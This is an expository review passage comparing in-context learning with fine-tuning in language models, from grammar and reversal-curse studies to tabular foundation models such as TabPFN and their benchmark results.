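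Accuracy over all 10,000 points was similar for the prompted and fine-tuned models and rose at a similar speed, but their errors differed. With few examples, the prompted model tended to give an example's label to other points in the same row or column of the grid, which shared one of its numbers. Its boundaries also tended toward the diagonal, where the rule becomes "which number is larger?". They were too steep when the true angle was 30° and too shallow when it was 60°. The fine-tuned model also learned the diagonal more easily than other slanted lines, but its bias toward the diagonal was weaker.

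These errors probably reflect expectations from pretraining, since comparing two numbers is common in ordinary text and separating points by a line at 30° is not. Fine-tuning seems to weaken such expectations, while examples in a prompt have to overcome them. Another result supports this. When "Baz" and "Rud" examples strictly alternated, the prompted model gave every query the label that came next in the alternation, even if the prompt already contained that point with the other label. Continuing a pattern often predicts text well, but here it made the examples useless for classifying the query.

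Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers clustered in two opposite directions, one for each label. When the examples were in the prompt instead, the activations still varied with the particular numbers in the input. Losing that detail might explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise worse, but the evidence is only correlational, and the loss did not visibly reduce accuracy on this task.

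### Strings from an invented language

In April 2026, Ghosh and colleagues tested a much richer kind of rule by writing grammars that generate strings of tokens. In one grammar, the smallest unit is a short run of digits, such as "3 1" or "1 2 3". Higher rules arrange these units into groups, and the groups into larger groups. A finished string has about 50 tokens. The prompt contains only strings, without separate inputs and labels, so this is in-context learning in the loose sense, but the model still has to infer one unknown set of rules from a sample.

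Ghosh and colleagues used six such languages and 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each model received between 1 and 1,024 strings, up to the number that fit in its prompt. They fine-tuned for 50 passes and kept the best pass. For prompting, they tried five settings for how often to repeat the strings and kept the best setting.

The test used new strings from the language and incorrect versions made by adding, deleting or replacing a single token. A model's score, called AUC, is the probability that its loss is lower on a randomly chosen correct string than on a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

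With enough strings, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. Prompting results were much more uneven, with family averages for up to 32 strings ranging from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Newer and larger models were not reliably better, since Llama-2-7B did well and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly. When both methods used the same number of strings, fine-tuning was ahead in most models of about 7 billion parameters, and its lead grew with more strings. Prompting came close in only a few models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

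Prompting also depended more than fine-tuning on which tokens the language used. When the grammar stayed the same, Qwen-2.5-7B learned least from its prompt if the strings consisted of tokens that had barely appeared in its pretraining. Fine-tuning can adjust how the model represents such tokens, whereas prompting has to use the existing representations.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the biases of prompting and fine-tuning by measuring whether the same test strings had low loss under both. The correlation between the losses was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of example strings grew. They conclude that the two methods learn in increasingly different ways. A simpler explanation for part of the decline may be that fine-tuning gets close to the strings' true probabilities while prompting remains less accurate. If both methods learned perfectly, their losses would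 match because both would assign every string its true probability.

The advantage of fine-tuning disappeared on languages with altered rules. Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five rules, for example by writing "1 3 2" for "1 2 3", and tested the models without showing them any altered strings. Fine-tuning and in-context learning did about equally well, but only on the language with one change. This result is weak evidence about learning, because nothing in the original strings indicates how the rules will change. A model that had learned the original language well should find every altered string improbable, so the test measures how well it can spot an additional error in a string that already looks wrong.

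### Facts that a model can use in only one direction

Fine-tuning can fail badly even when the training data fully determine the answer. Suppose we fine-tune a model on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" and then ask it who was the first woman to travel to space. The model has trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" and has to answer "B is what?". The training loss covered predicting the description after the name, but not the name after the description, which the question requires.

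Berglund and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and reported that such training makes the correct name no more likely than a random one. However, models can deduce the reverse relation if the sentence is in the prompt. Attention can then connect the question with the description and retrieve the name next to it.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two routes on such problems. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, then checked which of several possible answers it assigned the highest probability. They used Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities, comparisons between nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), syllogisms, and a large hierarchy of invented categories based on real animals and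 objects.

| Test | Fine-tuned on the facts | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the facts and inferences from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a celebrity from the description | Near zero | Near ceiling | About as high as with the prompt |
| Reverse a comparison between nonsense words | Lower than with the prompt | Somewhat higher | Higher still |
| Complete a syllogism | Above chance | Much higher | Highest overall |
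| Reverse a relation in the hierarchy | Above chance | Substantially higher | Also substantially higher |

Without the facts, the model scored no better than chance on the first three tests, so the facts had not appeared in its pretraining data. The near-zero score for celebrities is well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always chose names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question. The score therefore reflects a strong preference for the wrong names as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

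Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals in the hierarchy, which qualifies the original claim about reversals. If a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact gives it another way to associate eagles with birds. Prompting still did better, although Lampinen and colleagues gave the prompted model only one eighth of the documents in their largest datasets. Prompting hardly helped with categories about which the data stated a single fact. In a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompting was worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms, so the advantage of prompting depends on how well the model can learn in context.

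### Adding the missing inferences

The last column of the table shows a fix for fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues first had a language model write out what follows from the data. Given one sentence, the model produced rephrasings and reversals, such as "glon are less dangerous than femp". Given the whole dataset and one document, it drew conclusions that linked the document to the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned on the original data and these inferences.

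The inferences add no facts about the invented world, so the original data already contained enough information. The weights can also store the reversed facts. Ordinary fine-tuning fails because it stores facts without deriving their consequences, which the in-context learner can derive in advance.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a similar gap with 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered well with the news in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on it. The most effective remedy was to have the model write questions about each item and answer them with the item in its prompt, then fine-tune it on the questions and answers without the item. In the larger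 models, this nearly closed the gap for mathematics and coding. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on paraphrases was ineffective, presumably because a paraphrase repeats a fact without using it.

The model learned almost nothing when the news item preceded each question and answer in the training text, because the training signal was too small. For a model that gives the correct next token the probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$. Without the item, the model might give the right answer a probability of 0.25, so the gradient has size 0.75. With the item included, the probability might be 0.98, and the gradient has size 0.02. In-context learning then already produces the right answer, so training barely changes the weights. Park and colleagues observe that textbooks and scientific papers have this same form, with a definition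 first and its applications later.

### Why fine-tuning wins one comparison and loses the other

The two main studies test different kinds of generalisation. The language study tests generalisation to new inputs of one function, since every string is evidence about the same rules and the test strings come from the same source as the training strings. Repeated passes of gradient descent can fit those rules more closely, but a model given the strings in a prompt has no comparable way to keep improving.

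A question about a reversed fact is out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned model, because it requires an answer in a form that the training loss never included. The particular fact is new to the prompted model, but its training covered the operation, because many passages in ordinary text state a relation one way and later use it the other way. The altered grammars were also out-of-distribution, but there the strings gave no information about the right answer, so a better learning procedure could not have found it.

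A smaller experiment by Lampinen and colleagues supports this explanation. They invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, roughly like taking a derivative, and gave Gemini examples of it. Prompting did better with few examples, but as examples were added, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting stayed about the same. So when the task was to infer a procedure from examples, the result resembled the one for formal languages, even though the model and research group were the same as in the reversal experiments.

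Differences between the models may still explain part of the contrast. Ghosh and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash had been. Their MNLI results also complicate the comparison, because fine-tuning did better there even on types of text absent from the training examples. But those examples were labelled pairs from a single task and did not require the model to recombine separate facts.

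### Prompts with hundreds of examples

As prompts have grown longer, people have begun to use them for datasets that once required fine-tuning. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that 3 examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse, and its accuracy fell sharply beyond 900 examples. The 3 examples may have been enough only because the model recognized a task it already knew. The drop is more informative, because a good learning procedure shouldn't lose accuracy when it gets more data.

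Small models' scores can start to fall after far fewer examples. In *AdapShot* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters scored lower on all four tests with 128 examples than with 8, and on one test its score fell from 0.68 to 0.18. Choosing relevant examples with a keyword search didn't remove the problem. Two of three scores still fell when the number of examples rose from 256 to 512, one of them from 0.42 to 0.13.

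A model can therefore have room for more examples without being able to learn from them. Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts of up to 1,536 strings, or about 77,000 tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B accept 128,000 tokens, but both stopped improving before the longest prompts tested, and their losses then rose.

Further training can delay this plateau. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a language model that received additional pretraining for prompts with many examples. Its accuracy rose by about 15% between 8 and 512 examples and was still rising at 1,024. Over the same range, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7%, and o3-mini gained only 1.8% and declined after 64 examples. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but the comparison suggests that the early plateau comes from what the models were trained on, not from prompting itself. When extra examples stop helping also varies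 with the task, since Llama3-8B continued to learn the dividing line of Confavreux and colleagues from hundreds of examples.

### What each route costs and leaves behind

A prompted model reads the examples with every query, while fine-tuning processes them only during training. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so 50 passes of fine-tuning take about as much as reading the examples 150 times. By this rough estimate, fine-tuning takes less computation in total after about 150 queries, however many examples there are. Long prompts lower this number because the computation for attention grows faster than the length of the text. Storing the intermediate results for the examples and reusing them raises it, but the stored results take up memory, and each query still has to attend to them. Ghosh and colleagues measured higher memory use for fine-tuning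 than for prompting.

Context length also sets a hard limit on the number of examples in a prompt. At 50 tokens per string, a model that accepts 2,000 tokens has room for about 40 strings. Fine-tuning has no such limit.

A model retains what it learns from a prompt only while the prompt is in its context. This is a disadvantage for a task that comes up every day, since someone has to supply the examples each time, but it helps when the examples soon go out of date or when one model serves many users with different tasks. Fine-tuning makes the knowledge available without any examples, but it changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks.

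Fine-tuning can damage in-context learning. In most of Park and colleagues' training runs, as a model got better at answering questions without the news item in its prompt, it temporarily got worse at answering them with the item there. Longer training often restored the lost accuracy, but they could not identify what caused the loss. The loss resembles the competition between stored answers and in-context learning in small transformers, though the two may have different mechanisms. LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights, may limit the side effects of fine-tuning. In Confavreux and colleagues' experiments, it reduced but did not eliminate the collapse of the activations into two directions.

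Developers can also combine the routes by fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples. *Contrast Matters* tested this with four open models on translation, database queries and converting sentences into formal commands. The models kept a useful ability to learn from the prompt only if the training examples varied in how closely they resembled the query, both within a prompt and from one batch to the next. Models trained on such varied examples stayed accurate whether the prompt contained a near-duplicate of the query or nothing related to it.

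## Prediction on real tables: a learned procedure against methods fitted to each dataset

Predicting one column of a table from the others, such as a diagnosis from test results, is one of the most common uses of single-target learning. Gradient-boosted trees have been the leading method for about twenty years, and XGBoost and similar programs fit them to one table at a time. Some transformers now make these predictions in context, with the labelled rows as their prompt. People test them on real data, whereas most of the training experiments used artificial functions.

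### Training on invented datasets

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the prior-data fitted network, a transformer that learns from artificial datasets. It requires only a program that generates such datasets, which serves as the prior. For one of their networks, training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random design for a small neural network, and random weights to go with it.
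2. Draw random inputs and run them through the small network.
3. Label each output 1 if it is above the median and 0 otherwise.
4. Show the transformer all the inputs but only some of the labels, and adjust its weights to make the hidden labels more probable.

Let $D$ be the labelled examples, $x$ a query, and $q_\theta(y \mid x, D)$ the probability that the transformer gives to label $y$. Training minimises

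$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\big]$$

over datasets from the generator. Suppose that, given a particular $D$ and $x$, the generator produces the label 1 in 70% of cases. An output of 0.9 then has an average loss of 0.76, while an output of 0.7 has 0.61, the lowest possible. The loss therefore pushes the transformer toward the Bayes-optimal predictor for the generator.

Müller and colleagues then gave this network about 20 real datasets, each cut down to 30 labelled rows. Its average rank among eight methods was 2.8, against 3.4 for XGBoost. It took 13 seconds for all the datasets, while XGBoost took almost 21 hours, including the search for good settings. The researchers had made the task easier by removing tables with missing values and reducing every problem to two equally common classes.

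TabPFN applies the same idea with a much richer generator. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes its second version. The generator draws a random causal graph for each dataset and feeds noise into the nodes at the top. Each arrow transforms the values passing along it with a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that turns numbers into categories, and adds more noise. Some nodes become columns and another becomes the label. The label may be a cause of a column, as a disease is a cause of its symptoms. Training used around 100 million of these datasets and took two weeks on eight graphics cards.

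### One small table through both methods

Suppose a hospital has records of 400 patients, with eight measurements for each, and 100 of the patients returned within a month. The hospital wants to know the risk that a new patient will return within a month.

Boosting starts from the overall rate of 25%, which is a log-odds of −1.10, and fits a small tree to the errors of that prediction. If one leaf holds the 40 oldest patients, of whom 20 returned, its value in a common version of the method is the sum of their errors, 20 × 0.75 − 20 × 0.25 = 10, divided by 40 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5, or about 1.33. Adding a tenth of this to their log-odds raises their predicted risk from 25% to 27.6%. The next tree fits the remaining errors, and this may continue for several hundred trees.

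Someone also has to choose the number of trees, their depth and the step size. Trying 25 combinations on five splits of the data means fitting the whole sequence of trees 125 times before the final fit. The fitted model is a list of thresholds and leaf values, so the hospital could delete the 400 records and still get a prediction by following one path down each tree.

Nearly all of TabPFN's computation took place before the hospital had any data. The 400 labelled records and the new patient's row go into the network together. Every cell of the table has its own vector, and attention moves information first between the cells of a row and then between the cells of a column. The network outputs a probability for each class without changing any of its weights.

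The intermediate results for the 400 records don't depend on the new patient, so the hospital can store and reuse them. It then keeps the general weights, which are the same for every user, and a processed copy of its own data. For a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, Hollmann and colleagues report that reuse cut the core computation on an ordinary processor from 32 seconds to 0.1 seconds. TabPFN is still much slower at single predictions than CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. On a table of that size, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds per prediction with a graphics card, and CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds.

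### Accuracy on small public datasets

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 public datasets with at most 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 classes. They compared it with boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and linear models, and allowed up to four hours of tuning per dataset. CatBoost was the strongest competitor at its default settings.

| Average score | TabPFN, default | CatBoost, default | TabPFN, tuned | CatBoost, tuned |
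|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.968 | 0.875 |

The best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, so these scores are better for ranking the methods than for measuring how much they differ. The classification score is based on ROC AUC, the measure that Ghosh and colleagues used for their invented languages. If the best and worst methods on a dataset differ by 0.05 in ROC AUC, the default gap of 0.187 is a difference of less than 0.01 in ROC AUC.

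Default TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds for classification and beat every individual competitor tuned for four hours, so the paper claims a 5,140-fold speedup. The speedup excludes TabPFN's two weeks of training, which is reasonable if many people share the weights. TabPFN also ran on a graphics card, though Hollmann and colleagues report that the other methods did not benefit from one. Their experiment on the amount of data is more informative for comparing the two kinds of learning. With half the rows, TabPFN was as accurate as default CatBoost with all of them. The theory of learning from many tasks predicts this reduction in the number of examples needed.

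### Larger tables and newer rivals

The Nature paper lists Prior Labs, the company that sells TabPFN, among its authors' affiliations. The German software firm SAP announced plans to buy the company in May 2026, according to the University of Freiburg. The size limits below come from Prior Labs' own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
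| TabPFN v2 (the Nature paper) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Competing models differ mainly in their training data and in how they process a table before comparing its rows. Mitra trains on synthetic tables generated by a mix of causal models and tree ensembles (*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026), while TabDPT trains on real tables.

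Two public benchmarks compare these models with conventional methods. TabArena has 51 datasets, each with between 748 and 150,000 rows. Its curators chose them from 1,053, according to *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026). Each method gets an Elo rating, as in chess. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one method beats the other on a dataset. The second benchmark, BeyondArena, was introduced in *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026). It has 142 datasets, some much larger and many with test rows that differ systematically from the training rows.

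The ratings below are from October 2026. Cheng, Gao and colleagues published them in *TabAbax* (2026) alongside their own model, which came 11th of 99 entries on TabArena.

| Method | How it learns a new table | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | In context | 1,957 | 1,429 |
| LimiX-2 | In context | 1,948 | 1,289 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | In context | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| Google's TabFM | In context | 1,781 | 1,274 |
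| RealMLP, a neural network | Fitted, tuned and ensembled | 1,476 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | Fitted, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | Fitted, tuned and ensembled | 1,359 | 1,113 |

Ratings are comparable only within a column, because the benchmarks use different reference points. On the usual Elo scale, TabPFN-3.5 should beat RealMLP on about 90% of TabArena's datasets but only about 71% of BeyondArena's. So in-context models now lead on both benchmarks, but by much less on BeyondArena, which is harder.

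Prior Labs claims first place on both, with win rates of 96% and 79% against RealMLP. These are the company's own figures for Thinking, a slower variant that it offers through its paid service and that does not appear in the October tables.

The benchmarks are also not fully independent. Developers of TabPFN, the rival TabICLv2 and RealMLP helped write *Beyond IID*, and several of its contributors work at Prior Labs, according to its disclosure. Their data and code are public, though, and some of their findings count against their own models, which makes those findings more credible. An outside study, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to the new models. It found that conventional methods did as well on clinical predictions.

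### Where fitted methods keep an advantage

In June 2026, Purucker and colleagues found in-context models clearly ahead on half of the 142 datasets and level with the best conventional method on another 20%. The conventional methods won clearly on 42 datasets. Many of these were large, had test rows from a later period, or had columns with many categories, and these properties often occur together. When they separated the effects statistically, only two properties predicted a poor result for the in-context models, having more than 100,000 training rows and having grouped data. In a grouped test, all rows from one hospital or customer go into either training or testing, so the model has to predict for hospitals or customers it has no examples from.

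The difficulty with large tables is consistent with earlier results on long prompts. Cheng and colleagues report that TabICLv2 was trained on tables of at most 60,000 rows, so a table with a million rows is far longer than any prompt in its training. Prior knowledge also helps less when there is so much data, while a method that fits the table directly can keep using the additional rows.

The deficit on grouped data is harder to explain. The generator in the Nature paper hides labels in rows that come from the same process as the labelled rows, so training does not reward predictions that would hold up in a new hospital. The benefit conventional methods got from tuning on grouped splits can't be the main reason, because Purucker and colleagues found nearly the same ranking when they tuned on random splits. Part of the deficit may come from the benchmark, since TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially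 when they switched off the standard treatment of the column that identifies the group.

Newer models have narrowed these gaps. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional methods on grouped data up to 100,000 rows, but that tuned neural networks still lead on grouped and large datasets overall. Prior Labs also gave its models the group identifier, which the official procedure removes from some datasets, so its grouped results aren't strictly comparable.

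Cheng and colleagues discard synthetic training datasets whose columns barely predict the label, because a network learns little from them. They warn that this may hurt the network's predictions on real tables with weak signals and a lot of noise.

### From invented tables to real ones

No real table came from TabPFN's generator, so TabPFN's success on real tables is evidence of transfer beyond its training task distribution. By contrast, Garg and colleagues' transformer beat XGBoost on decision trees drawn from its own training distribution. It is difficult to measure how far TabPFN's transfer reaches, because the generator's designers tried to imitate real tables and nobody can say how probable a given real table would be under it. Real data also influence the generator indirectly. Müller and colleagues used six real datasets to choose their range of network designs, and Prior Labs adjusted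 its generator toward the wide, grouped and many-category tables on which earlier models had done poorly.

To measure how much the generator matters, Cheng and colleagues retrained TabICLv2's architecture on tasks from an improved generator. The rating rose from 1,688 to 1,916 on TabArena's regression datasets, about two thirds of their total gain, but by only 12 points on classification. Among other changes, they had stopped distorting regression labels in a way that made them less smooth. There are only 13 regression datasets, and several changes were made at once, so we can't credit the gain to any one change. But the same architecture clearly learned real functions better because its training tasks changed.

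A generator may not be necessary. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on a single real table. At each step they picked a random column as the label and a random subset of the others as inputs, which yields thousands of tasks from a table with only ten columns. A transformer trained only on a table about colleges came close to a random forest on 107 unrelated datasets. The model did barely better than guessing when trained on five of these tasks, but did well when trained on tens of thousands from the same table. Removing 70% of the rows did little harm, while removing 70% of the columns reduced the model to the level of a linear method. This matches the experiments on regression and scrambled digits, where the number of training tasks also determined whether a model could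 learn new ones.

Shaheen and colleagues think this result contradicts the Bayesian account of these models, which in their view requires the training distribution to cover the test tasks. They propose that the models work by retrieval, finding labelled rows similar to the query and combining their labels. In support, they report that models better at finding relevant rows predict better, and that forcing a network to behave like a nearest-neighbour method reduces its accuracy only slightly.

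The two accounts are easier to reconcile than this suggests. The Bayesian account identifies the predictor that training rewards on the training tasks, but not how a network computes it or how well the network predicts on other tasks. A retrieval procedure could come close to that predictor on the training tasks and still work on unrelated tables. But Bayes-optimality for a table about colleges can't explain good predictions of Californian house prices, so explaining them requires some account of the procedure itself.

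### Do these models replace specialised ones?

Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviews 186 papers and finds no evidence that foundation models have generally replaced specialised ones. Rezaee argues that equal accuracy is not enough to show replacement, because a model may have seen the test data, received extra information or passed the real computation to another program. One example is Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables written out as text. Its developers reported that it was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN. Later work found test data in its training set, and showed that the same base model, trained to follow instructions but not trained on tables, reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy. Rezaee also observes that developers who start from language often add special components for graphs or molecules, so the specialisation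 remains in another part of the system.

This criticism is aimed at models that process data as language. TabPFN contains no language model, and Rezaee treats it as a strong baseline that such models have to beat. The version in the Nature paper was trained only on invented tables, so it can't have memorised the test tables, and the contamination objection doesn't apply to it. The point about moved specialisation does apply, because people now design the training tasks instead of the learning rule. TabPFN's assumptions about tables are in the generator of its training data and partly in its architecture, which ignores the order of rows and columns. Having such assumptions isn't a defect, since every learner needs them.

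Whether TabPFN has replaced boosted trees depends on which property matters. Rezaee distinguishes accuracy, the number of examples needed, computation and the cost of deployment. On most small and medium tables, in-context models now match or beat trees on accuracy and the number of examples needed. A bank that must score each card payment within a millisecond, or a firm with tens of millions of rows, still has good reason to fit trees.

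These results don't show whether training on text, which creates much less need to use examples, produces a comparable learning procedure. TabPFN is designed so that the order of rows doesn't affect its predictions, and language models lack this property. But TabPFN's training doesn't teach it what column names mean. A language model given five patient records may predict well because it had already learned from text that smoking harms the lungs, and Rezaee finds that language models have their clearest advantage on tables when labels are this scarce. We would have to test such a model with the column names removed to find out how much it learned from the five records.
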